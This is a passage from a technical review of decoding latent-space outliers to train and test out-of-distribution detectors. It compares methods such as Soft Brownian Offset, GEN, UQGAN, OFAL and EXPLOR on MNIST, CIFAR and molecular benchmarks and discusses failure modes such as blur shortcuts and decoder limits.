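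Every outlier that passes through a decoder lies on the surface of outputs the decoder can produce, which includes Type II outliers and those from GEN, UQGAN and Soft Brownian Offset. *Beyond Empirical Support* defines outlier generation as a sampler that picks latent points outside the data, followed by a fixed generator that turns them into inputs. Type I outliers don't fit this definition, and they are the only ones here that can contain details the decoder cannot produce. Oberdiek and colleagues consider being limited to the decoder's outputs an advantage because it keeps their generator from making meaningless pixel noise, but they acknowledge that their classifier gets no training against small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

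Later methods keep parts of these designs. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) fits one Gaussian per class to a classifier's internal features and samples from their low-probability regions, without decoding the samples. *BOOD* (2025) looks for features near the boundaries between classes and decodes them with a diffusion model.

Two of the three studies report using real OOD data to compare settings. Vernekar and colleagues chose $\beta$, the weight of the outlier class and the learning rate partly by the AUROC on one real OOD dataset, which was notMNIST (letters in printed fonts) for MNIST and handwritten letters for Fashion-MNIST. They kept the same settings for all other OOD datasets. Oberdiek and colleagues compared settings on all the OOD datasets used in their final tests, but used separate validation images for the ID data. A developer without such data would have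 to reuse the published values or judge the outliers by eye, and neither study measured how much this would reduce performance.

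## Do the decoded outliers improve detectors and other models?

In published tests, decoded outliers have usually improved detection, mostly on test images that look very different from the training data. Gains were small when the test images were of the same kind as the training data but from unseen classes, and some detectors got worse. The main tests date from 2019 to 2022 and use small networks on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. They therefore show what the outliers add to a simple classifier, but don't show how the method compares with the best detectors of 2026.

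### Digits against printed letters

In 2021 Möller and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, moved its codes with each of their three samplers and decoded them. They then trained one detector on the digits alone and, for each sampler, another on the digits plus that sampler's outliers. The detectors had to tell new digits from the printed letters of notMNIST. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs, plus or minus two standard deviations, and the share of digit–letter pairs that the detector ranked wrongly.

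| Training outliers | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9685 ± 0.0037 | 3.15% |
| Shell around the centre (GHO) | 0.9888 ± 0.0049 | 1.12% |
| Hard Brownian Offset (HBO) | 0.9908 ± 0.0028 | 0.92% |
| Soft Brownian Offset (SBO) | 0.9843 ± 0.0045 | 1.57% |

Every sampler at least halved the ranking errors, but SBO came last, behind the much simpler shell. The ranges for SBO and the shell overlap, but they show the spread of single runs. The standard error of a five-run mean is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt5$, so the gap of 0.0045 is about three standard errors. SBO's disadvantage is therefore probably real in this set-up, while the gap between the shell and HBO could be chance. SBO may do worse because its softness lets some walks stop among the real codes, which decode to ordinary digits.

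The comparison may overstate how useful the outliers are. The detector's training method is designed to use outliers, so the version without them lacks part of its objective. The experiment has no version trained on random noise instead, which would have shown whether the position of the outliers matters. NotMNIST is also an easy test. In Vernekar and colleagues' experiments, a plain digit classifier already separated it from MNIST with an AUROC of 0.974.

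### Letters became easy, unseen digits did not

Vernekar and colleagues tested their own outliers in 2019 on a wider range of images. They trained a classifier with an extra class for outliers and compared it with Lee and colleagues' adversarial-network method and with two detectors that need no outliers for training, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN rescales the classifier's logits and slightly alters each input to separate the scores of ID and OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features lie from the average features of each class. The table shows the FPR95 in percent, where lower is better.

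| Training data | Test outliers | Plain softmax | Lee and colleagues | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Vernekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 31.2 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 13.1 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten letters | 88.1 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
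| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Clothing classes 0–4 | Clothing classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 75.8 | 19.7 |

The drop on handwritten letters is large, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on digits and from 91.9% to 91.2% on clothing. The method was also more consistent than the competing methods. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, did well on most outliers when trained on clothing but accepted 94.2% of clothing pictures when trained on digits. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector even had an advantage, because the researchers tuned them separately for each set of test outliers.

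The exception is digits 5–9, where the outliers raised the FPR95 above that of the plain classifier. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network, reached 15.7% without any outliers.

The clothing result looks much better, but the split is fairly easy because most of the unseen classes look unlike the training data. The training classes are all tops, trousers, dresses and coats, while the unseen classes are sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Only the shirts closely resemble the training data, and they make up a fifth of the unseen images. A detector that accepted every shirt and rejected every other unseen image would have an FPR95 of 20%, close to the observed 19.7%. The detector's errors may therefore be mostly shirts, but the published results do not break them down by class.

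The researchers chose their settings using the test outliers from two of the rows, MNIST against notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST against handwritten letters, so those rows are not independent tests. They also tried two ways of scoring unusualness and reported whichever worked better. Each result is a single number without a spread over repeated runs.

The results also don't separate the effects of the two types of outlier. The Type I outliers are nearly the same as digits with faint random noise, and training on noise did little to help detect letters in the experiment of Hein and colleagues. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the Type II outliers, which pass through the decoder. The evidence is indirect, because Hein and colleagues used a flat-output loss and noise images without digits.

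### A common test for the trained generators

Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that GEN detected unseen classes well. They trained it on five classes and tested it on an equal mix of those and the other five. Its AUROC was 0.965 on MNIST, about the same as the 0.966 of Lee and colleagues' method, and 0.775 on CIFAR-10, the best of the methods they compared. Oberdiek and colleagues re-implemented GEN and got only 0.889 on MNIST and 0.656 on CIFAR-10 with the same splits.

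They followed the published settings and used the original code where they could, but chose their own classifiers and kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. Under the same conditions, the MNIST score of Lee and colleagues' method changed much less than GEN's, from 0.966 to 0.953. GEN therefore seems more sensitive to training details, so its original scores are a poor guide to what a new user would get.

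The re-implementation is part of the broadest common test of these methods. Oberdiek and colleagues split each of four datasets by class, trained on half of the classes, and used images from the other half as near-OOD examples. They added far-OOD images from other collections and calculated one AUROC over the whole mixture. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet slightly larger ones in 200. The column for real outliers shows the better result from two classifiers trained on images from the same OOD collections as the test.

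| Training classes | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble | GEN | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0–4 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 0–4 | 0.725 | 0.776 | 0.742 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.896 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-100 0–49 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.929 |
| Tiny ImageNet 0–99 | 0.615 | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.950 | 0.958 |

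The ensemble averages five separately trained networks, and the dropout versions average 50 predictions. On the three sets of colour photographs, detectors trained with either kind of generated outlier beat every detector trained without them. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 87.7% for softmax, 45.4% for GEN and 45.8% for UQGAN. Lee and colleagues' method, which generates its outliers directly as images, reached an AUROC of 0.733 there, hardly better than softmax. This suggests that generating outliers in a latent space works better, although the methods also use different losses.

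### One collection accounts for most of the gain

The pooled scores hide large differences between the OOD collections. A pooled AUROC is the average of the collections' AUROCs, weighted by their number of images. SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, supplies 26,032 of the 61,032 OOD images in the CIFAR-10 test, so it gets 43% of the weight, while the unseen CIFAR-10 classes get only 8%.

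GEN raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.710 to 0.984. SVHN has a weight of 0.43 in the pooled score, so this gain accounts for about 0.12 of GEN's total gain of 0.135 over softmax, or 87%. On the unseen CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC rose only from 0.645 to 0.656, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.739 to 0.724.

The results for each collection make it possible to recalculate the pooled AUROC without SVHN:

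| Training classes | Softmax | Dropout | Ensemble | GEN | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 0–4 | 0.737 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-100 0–49 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.697 |
| Tiny ImageNet 0–99 | 0.597 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.776 | 0.587 | 0.903 |

This changes the ranking. On CIFAR-100, GEN and UQGAN fall below the plain classifier, and the ensemble, which uses no outliers, is best. On CIFAR-10, dropout without outliers does about as well as UQGAN without dropout. UQGAN with dropout still leads on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

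Its lead on Tiny ImageNet is hard to explain. Adding dropout to UQGAN raised the AUROC from 0.555 to 0.951 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.617 to 0.998 on MNIST, although dropout without outliers reached only 0.563 and 0.710. The study does not investigate why the combination works so much better than either part alone. GEN's result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.117 on Fashion-MNIST.

### Unseen classes remain hard

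The near-OOD results are the most relevant to the problem that synthetic outliers are meant to solve. On unseen CIFAR-10 classes, UQGAN with dropout had an AUROC of 0.713, the highest of the methods that used no real outliers, compared with 0.645 for softmax. It matched the ensemble at 0.670 on unseen CIFAR-100 classes and reached 0.620 on Tiny ImageNet, where dropout alone reached 0.611.

These scores are too low for reliable use. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, UQGAN with dropout accepted 84% of images from unseen classes on CIFAR-10, 88% on CIFAR-100 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet.

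Real outliers did not solve the problem either. The best classifier trained with them reached 0.732 on unseen CIFAR-10 classes, even though its training data included images of those classes. A network could probably do better, since ordinary classifiers distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes quite well. The images of unseen classes may have had little influence on training because the mixture also contained many house numbers and other far-OOD images.

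The digit results are more troubling because the generated outliers often made detection worse. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for classifiers trained on digits 0–4. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

| Method | Digits 5–9 | Handwritten letters | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.2 | 29.3 | 5.5 |
| Dropout | 17.3 | 26.7 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble | 16.9 | 24.7 | 3.8 |
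| GEN | 40.5 | 3.6 | 37.0 |
| UQGAN | 38.7 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| UQGAN with dropout | 24.5 | 12.5 | 6.0 |

GEN made almost no errors on the letters, but it almost doubled the errors on unseen digits and did much worse on Omniglot. Oberdiek and colleagues describe UQGAN as particularly strong on unseen digits, and with dropout it has the highest AUROC on them (0.955) among the methods that don't use real outliers. At the 95% threshold, however, it accepted more unseen digits than the plain classifier did. An ensemble would have been a better choice for anyone who has to pick a threshold.

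Vernekar and colleagues found the same pattern with different outliers. For their classifier of digits 0–4, the FPR95 fell from 25.3% to 3.7% on letters but rose from 18.2% to 23.0% on digits 5–9.

### Did the detectors learn to recognise blur?

The classifiers may have learned to reject images with soft edges like those of decoded images, and this shortcut could explain why letters and house numbers became so easy to detect. EMNIST letters have softer edges than MNIST digits because the scans were blurred slightly before being shrunk, and many SVHN pictures are small, smooth crops without fine detail. Digits 5–9 went through the same processing as digits 0–4, so softness doesn't distinguish them, and Omniglot characters have thin strokes.

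The SVHN scores also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, GEN and UQGAN reached 0.984 and 0.985, while the two classifiers trained on real SVHN images reached only 0.969 and 0.895. It would be surprising if outliers made from photographs of animals and vehicles worked better than real images of house numbers, unless the two shared some simple property.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Fashion-MNIST pictures also contain less fine detail than photographs, but GEN detected them no better than softmax did. UQGAN's output is sharper than a VAE's, yet its gain on SVHN was as large as GEN's. UQGAN's output may still be soft enough for the shortcut to work. A simple test would be to blur ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs and count how many the detector rejects. If it rejects most of them, its success on SVHN is weak evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar content.

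### Where this leaves outlier synthesis

In the common test, methods that generate outliers had mixed results against detectors that need none. Generated outliers helped most with house numbers, and UQGAN with dropout was often the best overall. Ensembles and dropout did as well or better on unseen digits, unseen CIFAR-100 classes and several of the far-OOD collections. Ensembles and dropout also have no generator to tune on OOD images.

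None of the four studies reports results on OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark that lists near-OOD and far-OOD scores separately for many detectors. Their results cannot be compared with its rankings, because AUROC depends heavily on the classifier and the mix of test images. For example, with a classifier of digits 0–4, the plain softmax score had an FPR95 of 0.2% on Omniglot in Vernekar and colleagues' experiments and 5.5% in Oberdiek and colleagues' experiments.

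The gap between decoded and real outliers is clearer, since training with each took place under the same conditions. On CIFAR-100, real outliers gave an AUROC of 0.929, and UQGAN with dropout gave 0.808. The real outliers came from the same datasets as the test outliers, an advantage nobody has in practice. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also preferred real outliers when the training and test datasets were different.

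### Effects on ordinary classification

UQGAN's outliers improved the classification of familiar images in some cases. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy rose from 82.4% with softmax to 87.3% with UQGAN, and from 85.1% to 90.3% with dropout. Classifiers trained with real outliers stayed below 84%, so training on outliers does not raise accuracy by itself. UQGAN's out-of-class images may sharpen the borders between classes in a way that distant outliers cannot.

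The benefit does not hold for every method and dataset. Without dropout, UQGAN was slightly less accurate than softmax on Tiny ImageNet (34.3% versus 36.1%). GEN lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.1% to 30.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

A deployed classifier also misclassifies some familiar images. Oberdiek and colleagues trained a second model to use each method's uncertainty scores and class probabilities to sort images into correctly classified, misclassified and OOD. On CIFAR-10, the second model recognised more of the OOD images with UQGAN and dropout than with dropout alone (82.5% against 77.4%) and more of the correctly classified ones (79.6% against 72.2%), but fewer of the misclassified ones (47.6% against 52.5%). It needed real OOD images for training.

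Sensoy and colleagues also tested GEN on adversarial images, which an attacker makes by nudging every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. GEN's accuracy fell as the nudges grew, as the other networks' did, but its uncertainty rose close to the maximum, so the outliers made its wrong answers easier to spot.

### Extending the training data for molecules

A detector learns to reject unfamiliar inputs, but in drug discovery the unfamiliar molecules are often the interesting ones. Chemists use a model to rank huge catalogues of molecules by how likely each is to have a given biological effect, then test only those at the top of the list. *Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (Qu, Vaduri and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses latent codes outside the data to make predictions more reliable for unfamiliar molecules.

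Their method, EXPLOR, first shifts the latent codes so that their mean is zero. It then moves each code $z$ straight outwards by a random factor:

$$z'=(1+|\epsilon|)\,z,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

If $z=(3,4)$ and $\epsilon=-0.2$, the new code is $(3.6,4.8)$, and its distance from the centre grows from 5 to 6. The true label of such a point is unknown, so the method uses the predictions of 1,024 small classifiers, each trained on a different random subset of the molecules and their features. A neural network with 1,024 outputs then learns to match all these predictions on both the real molecules and the expanded ones. The final prediction averages the outputs of the network and the original classifiers.

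Purely radial movement would be a poor way to make outliers for a detector, because a code pushed outwards from one cluster may land in another. That matters less here, because the point gets its label from the classifiers instead of being labelled an outlier.

To test the method on unfamiliar molecules, Qu and colleagues divided each dataset into five clusters, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They measured the average precision at the top of the ranked list, up to the point where it contains 20% of the active molecules. The table shows this precision, in percent, for EXPLOR, an ordinary neural network and the best rival method in this test.

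| Property | Ordinary network | Best rival | EXPLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the hERG heart channel | 91.9 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Toxicity to A549 lung cells | 84.2 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| Effect on the liver enzyme CYP2D6 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Causing mutations (Ames test) | 94.5 | 90.0 | 95.5 |

EXPLOR was best on all four, with large gains on two. Its predictions were also more stable over 30 rounds of training on random parts of the data. Their variance for unfamiliar molecules was 0.015 to 0.019, compared with 0.117 to 0.156 for an ordinary network. A chemist who retrained the model would therefore get a similar list of candidates.

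Much of this improvement probably comes from combining many classifiers. In another comparison, the small classifiers alone reached an average precision of 95.9%, and the full method reached 96.6%. When simple decision trees replaced the small classifiers, the scores were 92.2% and 94.2%. The outward scaling can account for only part of those differences, since the full method also adds the neural network. Scaling the codes is evidently not enough by itself, because one rival method, NCDG, received the same scaled data and still did worse than the ordinary network on all four properties.

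The experiments also did not test decoding. The latent space came from principal component analysis, a linear compression method that reduced each molecule's 1,024-bit description to 128 numbers. Qu and colleagues trained their models directly on those numbers, so the expanded codes never had to be decoded into valid molecules.

### Harder digits from easy ones

*OFAL* (Khorsand and Pourahmadi, 2025) decodes new latent codes into images and uses them to improve a digit classifier. The paper is about active learning, which tries to reach high accuracy with few labels by choosing the most informative examples for a person to label. OFAL replaces the person with the classifier's own predictions. It takes unlabelled digits that the classifier recognises with at least 99% confidence, treats the predicted labels as correct, and changes the digits until the classifier is less confident.

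The method encodes the digit with a VAE, then moves the code in small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's uncertainty. A penalty keeps the code near its starting point. Without the VAE, the same procedure changes individual pixels and produces meaningless specks instead of a stranger-looking digit.

The uncertainty measure uses dropout to get $T$ different predictions $p_1,\dots,p_T$ for the same image. With $H$ for entropy, it is

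$$H\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\Big]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T H[p_t].$$

Suppose one prediction gives probability 1 to a 4 and another gives probability 1 to a 9. Their average is split evenly between the two digits and has an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the measure is $0.69-0=0.69$. If both predictions are split evenly between 4 and 9, the measure is $0.69-0.69=0$. The measure therefore rises with disagreement between predictions, which more training data can reduce, but not with ambiguity in the image itself.

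The steps stop when the probabilities of the two most likely digits differ by less than 0.4, for example at 0.67 and 0.29. Continuing to a tie produced images that people might label differently. The researchers chose 0.4 based on how the images looked and how much they helped the classifier.

A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled MNIST digits had an accuracy of 93.0%. Each round of OFAL added 200 confidently recognised real digits and 200 altered copies, and after 12 rounds the accuracy was 95.7%. After a person then labelled 200 well-chosen digits, the classifier matched one that had used 2,000 such labels without OFAL.

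It is unclear how much the altered digits contributed, because the 12 rounds also added 2,400 real digits, almost all correctly labelled. That is more than twice the size of the original labelled set. Khorsand and Pourahmadi argue that those digits teach the classifier little because it already recognises them, but they did not train a version on the real digits alone. The test also covers only MNIST, where a code of 10 numbers is enough for good reconstructions.

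OFAL labels a moved code the opposite way from outlier training. It still labels an altered 7 as a 7, whereas GEN would use a similar image to train its classifier to find no evidence for a 7. Both labels can be right if GEN's images have moved farther from the original, but neither method checks what the decoded image shows.

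## Is a point outside the latent data also an outlier once it is decoded?

Soft Brownian Offset can guarantee a minimum distance between latent codes, but a detector trains on the decoded images, which are all labelled "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Möller and colleagues call these images "implicitly" OOD. Vernekar and colleagues state the assumption behind the label, which is that a smooth decoder should map codes from sparse regions of the latent space to inputs from sparse regions of the input space.

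A smooth decoder doesn't guarantee that a point outside the latent data will decode to an outlier. Many image decoders end in a sigmoid function, which squeezes every pixel into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the input to the sigmoid is 3 for a pixel in a pen stroke and −3 for a pixel in the background, giving them brightness 0.95 and 0.05. If moving the code far outwards doubles both inputs, the brightness changes to 0.998 and 0.002, so the image gains only a little contrast.

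A point far from the latent data can therefore decode to an ordinary image or to nonsense. The decoder can also leave the same artifacts on every image it generates, and it may be unable to generate the objects that matter.

### Distant codes that decode to ordinary digits

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) trained autoencoders with two-dimensional latent spaces on a few MNIST digits at a time. They decoded a grid of latent points, then ran each image back through the autoencoder to see how well it reconstructed its own output.

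When the autoencoder was trained on 0s and 1s, a sparsely populated region at the edge of the 1s in latent space decoded to strongly slanted 1s. These are unusual, but people do write them, and Bouman and Heskes count them as normal data. Sampling outliers there would train a detector to reject real 1s. The gap between the two digits, however, decoded to a hybrid of a 0 and a 1. When the autoencoder was trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, a point outside the data decoded to a figure that shared some features with those digits but was not a digit. The hybrid and this figure are good synthetic outliers because they are close to the data but clearly not part of it.

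All three images came from places with few or no training codes, so it was impossible to tell from this alone which of them was an ordinary digit. The low-error regions also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes disappeared from one round of training to the next. Inspecting one trained model is therefore of little use for predicting where these regions will be in another.

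The harm from false outliers depends on where they are. Suppose a classifier with an extra outlier class trains on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, and a fifth of the synthetic ones are ordinary digits with the same mix of styles as the real ones. The best possible classifier then gives a real digit an outlier probability of

$$\frac{0.2}{1+0.2}\approx0.17,$$

which leaves room to accept it. If the false outliers are concentrated among slanted 1s and outnumber the real ones there by three to one, the probability for a slanted 1 is 0.75. False labels thus do the most damage to rare but valid inputs, which are exactly what samplers near the edge of the data tend to produce.

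Latent outliers that decode to ordinary images also distort tests of finished models. If a decoded image is an ordinary digit 1, a classifier that confidently labels it 1 is correct, but the test counts this as overconfidence.

### How often does a moved code change its label?

A direct measurement would count how many decoded images people still recognise as digits at increasing distances from the data. *ELVAE* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar measurement, using a classifier instead of people. ELVAE is a VAE whose encoder also estimates the uncertainty in each code's position. Wang encoded 10,000 test images, added random steps to the codes, and compared the classifier's label for each resulting image with its label for the image decoded from the original code.

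On MNIST, with codes of 8 numbers, steps with a typical length of 0.65 changed the label of 4.3% of images, and steps with a typical length of 1.9 changed the label of 14.1%.

These steps are short for an outlier sampler. If the 60,000 training codes followed a standard Gaussian, a typical test code would be about 0.8 from its nearest training code, and most of the longer steps would end at points only slightly more isolated than that. An unchanged label also doesn't prove that the image is still a digit, because the classifier assigns one of ten labels even to a meaningless shape. The figures do show that moving a code within or just beyond the data usually leaves the apparent class unchanged.

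The short and long steps came from two components of the encoder's uncertainty, and nearly all of the difference between their rates came from the length of the steps. The second component had seemed more than three times as disruptive as the first, but when Wang rescaled the steps so that both components had the same average squared length, the rates became 4.3% and 4.6%.

A similar control reduced the study's main effect. Wang used the encoder's uncertainty about a code's position both to rank the images and to set the size of their steps, so more uncertain images received larger steps. The most uncertain fifth of images changed label 1.98 times as often as the least uncertain fifth on MNIST, and 1.66 times as often on Fashion-MNIST. When every image in a class received steps of the same scale, the ratios fell to 1.33 and 1.16. This removed about two thirds of the excess over 1 on MNIST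 and about three quarters on Fashion-MNIST.

Some images are still more sensitive than others to steps of equal length. When Wang applied such steps to all MNIST codes, with no preferred direction, another score from the same encoder separated more sensitive from less sensitive images by a factor of 1.69. But any claim that one sampler or region of the latent space gives stranger outliers needs to be tested at equal step length.

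In Wang's data, when codes were moved by steps of equal size, the 20% of images with codes farthest from the origin changed label about a third as often as the 20% with codes closest to it. The classes probably meet near the middle of the latent space and spread apart towards the outside. This matters for samplers that push codes outwards, because a step from the outer edge may be more likely to produce another example of the same class than an equal step near the centre.

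### Meaningless output

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) decodes random codes with autoencoders trained on digits and on faces, and the results are unrecognisable. For a face model, such an image might be a patchwork of skin tones without eyes or a mouth. It is correctly labelled an outlier, but the detector may learn very little from it.

Every autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs already separated those photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 1.0, although most of the same models failed badly on images of house numbers. A training set full of meaningless decoded images could therefore look successful, because the detector would easily separate them from the data and would also pass a test on noise.

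Meaningless outliers in test data waste the developer's time. A developer learns little about how the software handles a real cyclist from a predicted path that goes through a building. Möller and colleagues suspected that some of their paths at the largest distance were like this. Dropping the most distant outliers helps only if decoded examples get stranger as latent distance grows, but a point in a gap between classes can be close to the codes of real examples and still decode to a blur.

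### Has the detector learned to spot the decoder?

A detector trained on valid and meaningful outliers can still learn to reject blur instead of unfamiliar content. It would then accept a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal as in-distribution and reject a slightly blurred photograph of a familiar one.

A simple control removes most of this shortcut. The developer encodes and decodes each ID training image without moving its code, then adds the result to the training set with its original class label. With $\ell$ for the classification loss, $h$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder and $z'$ for a moved code, the training loss becomes

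$$\mathbb E_x\big[\ell(x,y)\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[\ell(g(h(x)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{z'}\big[\ell(g(z'),\text{out})\big].$$

The middle term is a control. Because it leaves the decoder's traces in both familiar and unfamiliar images, the detector has to rely on the changes caused by moving the latent code.

Neither Möller and colleagues nor Vernekar and colleagues report this control. The printed losses for GEN, by Sensoy and colleagues, and UQGAN, by Oberdiek and colleagues, also contrast original ID images with decoded outliers. So none of these four studies shows how much of its improvement would remain under this control.

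Wang includes a control, decoded images whose codes were not moved, but uses it to evaluate a generator and not to train a detector. The results in the table show why the control matters, giving the error rate of a classifier trained only on original images.

| Test images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Decoded, code not moved | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| Decoded, code moved | 22.5% | 22.8% |

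On MNIST, decoding alone raised the error rate by 17 percentage points, and moving the code added only 0.4. Without the middle row, the whole increase would seem to come from unusual codes. Moving the code added little partly because some steps corrected errors while others caused them. Wang's autoencoders were small and produced visibly smoothed images, so better ones should lose less.

The control has its own weaknesses. Codes in a gap between clusters can decode to blurrier images than codes inside a cluster, so the detector can still use a weaker version of the same shortcut. Decoding may also change the class of some ID images without changing their labels. For example, the decoder might turn a badly written 4 into a 9 that is still labeled as a 4.

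Another test requires no retraining. The developer passes held-out ID images through the autoencoder and runs the trained detector on the reconstructions. If the detector accepts 95% of the originals but only 40% of their reconstructions, it is mostly responding to the effects of decoding.

Another way to remove the difference is to give the detector only decoded images, both in training and in use. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) does this with a collision predictor for a small robot, which receives each camera image only after a VAE has reconstructed it, but the VAE may remove an unfamiliar object before the image reaches the predictor. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents a newer method, intended to produce outliers that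 match real images in irrelevant regions and differ only in meaning.

### Objects the decoder cannot draw

A decoder can only produce images that correspond to some code. An unfamiliar image $x^*$ is within its reach if

$$\min_z\lVert g(z)-x^*\rVert$$

is small. A decoder with one grey channel can never produce a red traffic light, however far a sampler moves the code. With colour images the limits are harder to see. A decoder trained on city streets may combine familiar cars, walls and shadows in new ways, but it has had no reason to learn the shape of a kangaroo.

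McAllister and colleagues expect a VAE's encoder to filter out features of an OOD input that varied little in training, and its decoder to fill in familiar ones. They use this tendency in robot navigation. A robot in a building with an unfamiliar wall colour can still navigate if the VAE replaces the colour with a familiar one, and they found that reconstructions in different colours did not lead to different collision predictions. An outlier sampler needs the decoded output to keep the unfamiliar feature, because that feature may be what makes the input OOD.

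By recombining features it has learned, a decoder can still produce some images unlike its training data. An autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on MNIST could rebuild characters from other alphabets, fragments of digits and completely black images, but not a shirt. A 4 laid over a 7 gives a shape like a 9, so a decoder trained without 9s may still be able to draw one. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles rebuilt images of house numbers surprisingly well.

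That last result offers another explanation for the large gains on house numbers in the tests of GEN and UQGAN. Yoon and colleagues observe that simple images tend to be among those a decoder can produce. House numbers are simple compared with photographs of animals, so outliers from a CIFAR-10 decoder may have resembled them in simplicity as well as blur. Because blurred images are also simple, the two explanations are hard to separate.

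With even a few examples of the objects that matter, a developer can measure how closely the decoder can reproduce them by searching for the code whose decoded image is closest to each example. A failed reconstruction by the full autoencoder is weaker evidence that the decoder can't produce an object, because the encoder may have missed a suitable code. A detector trained on other outliers might still reject an object the decoder can't produce, but it won't have trained on such objects directly.

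### Unseen inputs with ordinary codes

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an OOD input can have a code close to the training codes. An encoder that reduces 784 pixels to 8 numbers must give many different images the same code, or nearly the same one. A sampler that only picks points far from the training codes never places an outlier in this region.

Much of the evidence comes from detectors that use an autoencoder's reconstruction error, on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. Yoon and colleagues tested this by leaving one digit out of MNIST training at a time. When they left out the 1s, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.131, far worse than guessing, which means it rebuilt an unseen 1 better than a familiar digit about 87% of the time. This is probably because a 1 is a single stroke that also occurs in other digits. The VAE's reconstruction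 error gave 0.391. Averaged over all ten digits, the AUROC was 0.677 for the plain autoencoder and 0.839 for the VAE. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it was 0.175 for the plain autoencoder and 0.191 for the VAE.

Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can fail completely to detect outliers, because they reconstruct without error every point on a flat surface that passes through the data and extends to infinity. If the data lie along the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly. A latent sampler could in principle cover this failure, because the code of (1000, 1000) is as extreme as the point itself. ReLU networks can behave the same way beyond the edge of the data, where no more units switch on or off.

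OOD inputs that are reconstructed well from ordinary codes are the harder case for a sampler. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) describes how a decoder can "tear" a region of the latent space, so that neighbouring codes decode to very different images. An OOD input and an in-distribution one can then have almost the same code, and the decoder can reconstruct both well. This requires a very steep decoder. If two codes are 0.1 apart and their images are 10 apart, the decoder has multiplied the distance by 100. VAE training discourages such steepness around the training codes but does not rule it out.

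In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) plotted the codes of unfamiliar CIFAR-100 photographs in a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Most lay between the centres of the familiar classes. This supports samplers that fill the gaps between classes over those that only surround the data, although a flattened plot of a large latent space is a rough guide.

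Their detector accepts an input only if its code lies in the ID region and the reconstruction error is small. The second condition can catch an unfamiliar input with an ordinary code if the decoder reconstructs it badly. The two conditions are evidently not enough for varied photographs. The AUROC on unseen classes was 0.984 for MNIST, but only 0.766 for CIFAR-10 and 0.690 for CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers reached 0.972, 0.878 and 0.831 on the same datasets.

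A detector trained on decoded outliers takes the image as input rather than its code, so it may reject an unseen input that the autoencoder cannot distinguish from the data. To do so, it must generalise from outliers generated elsewhere in the latent space.

### Can imperfect outliers still help?

Defenders of the method can argue that an outlier doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Yoon and colleagues provide good evidence for this with their normalised autoencoder, which trains against images derived from its own decoder.

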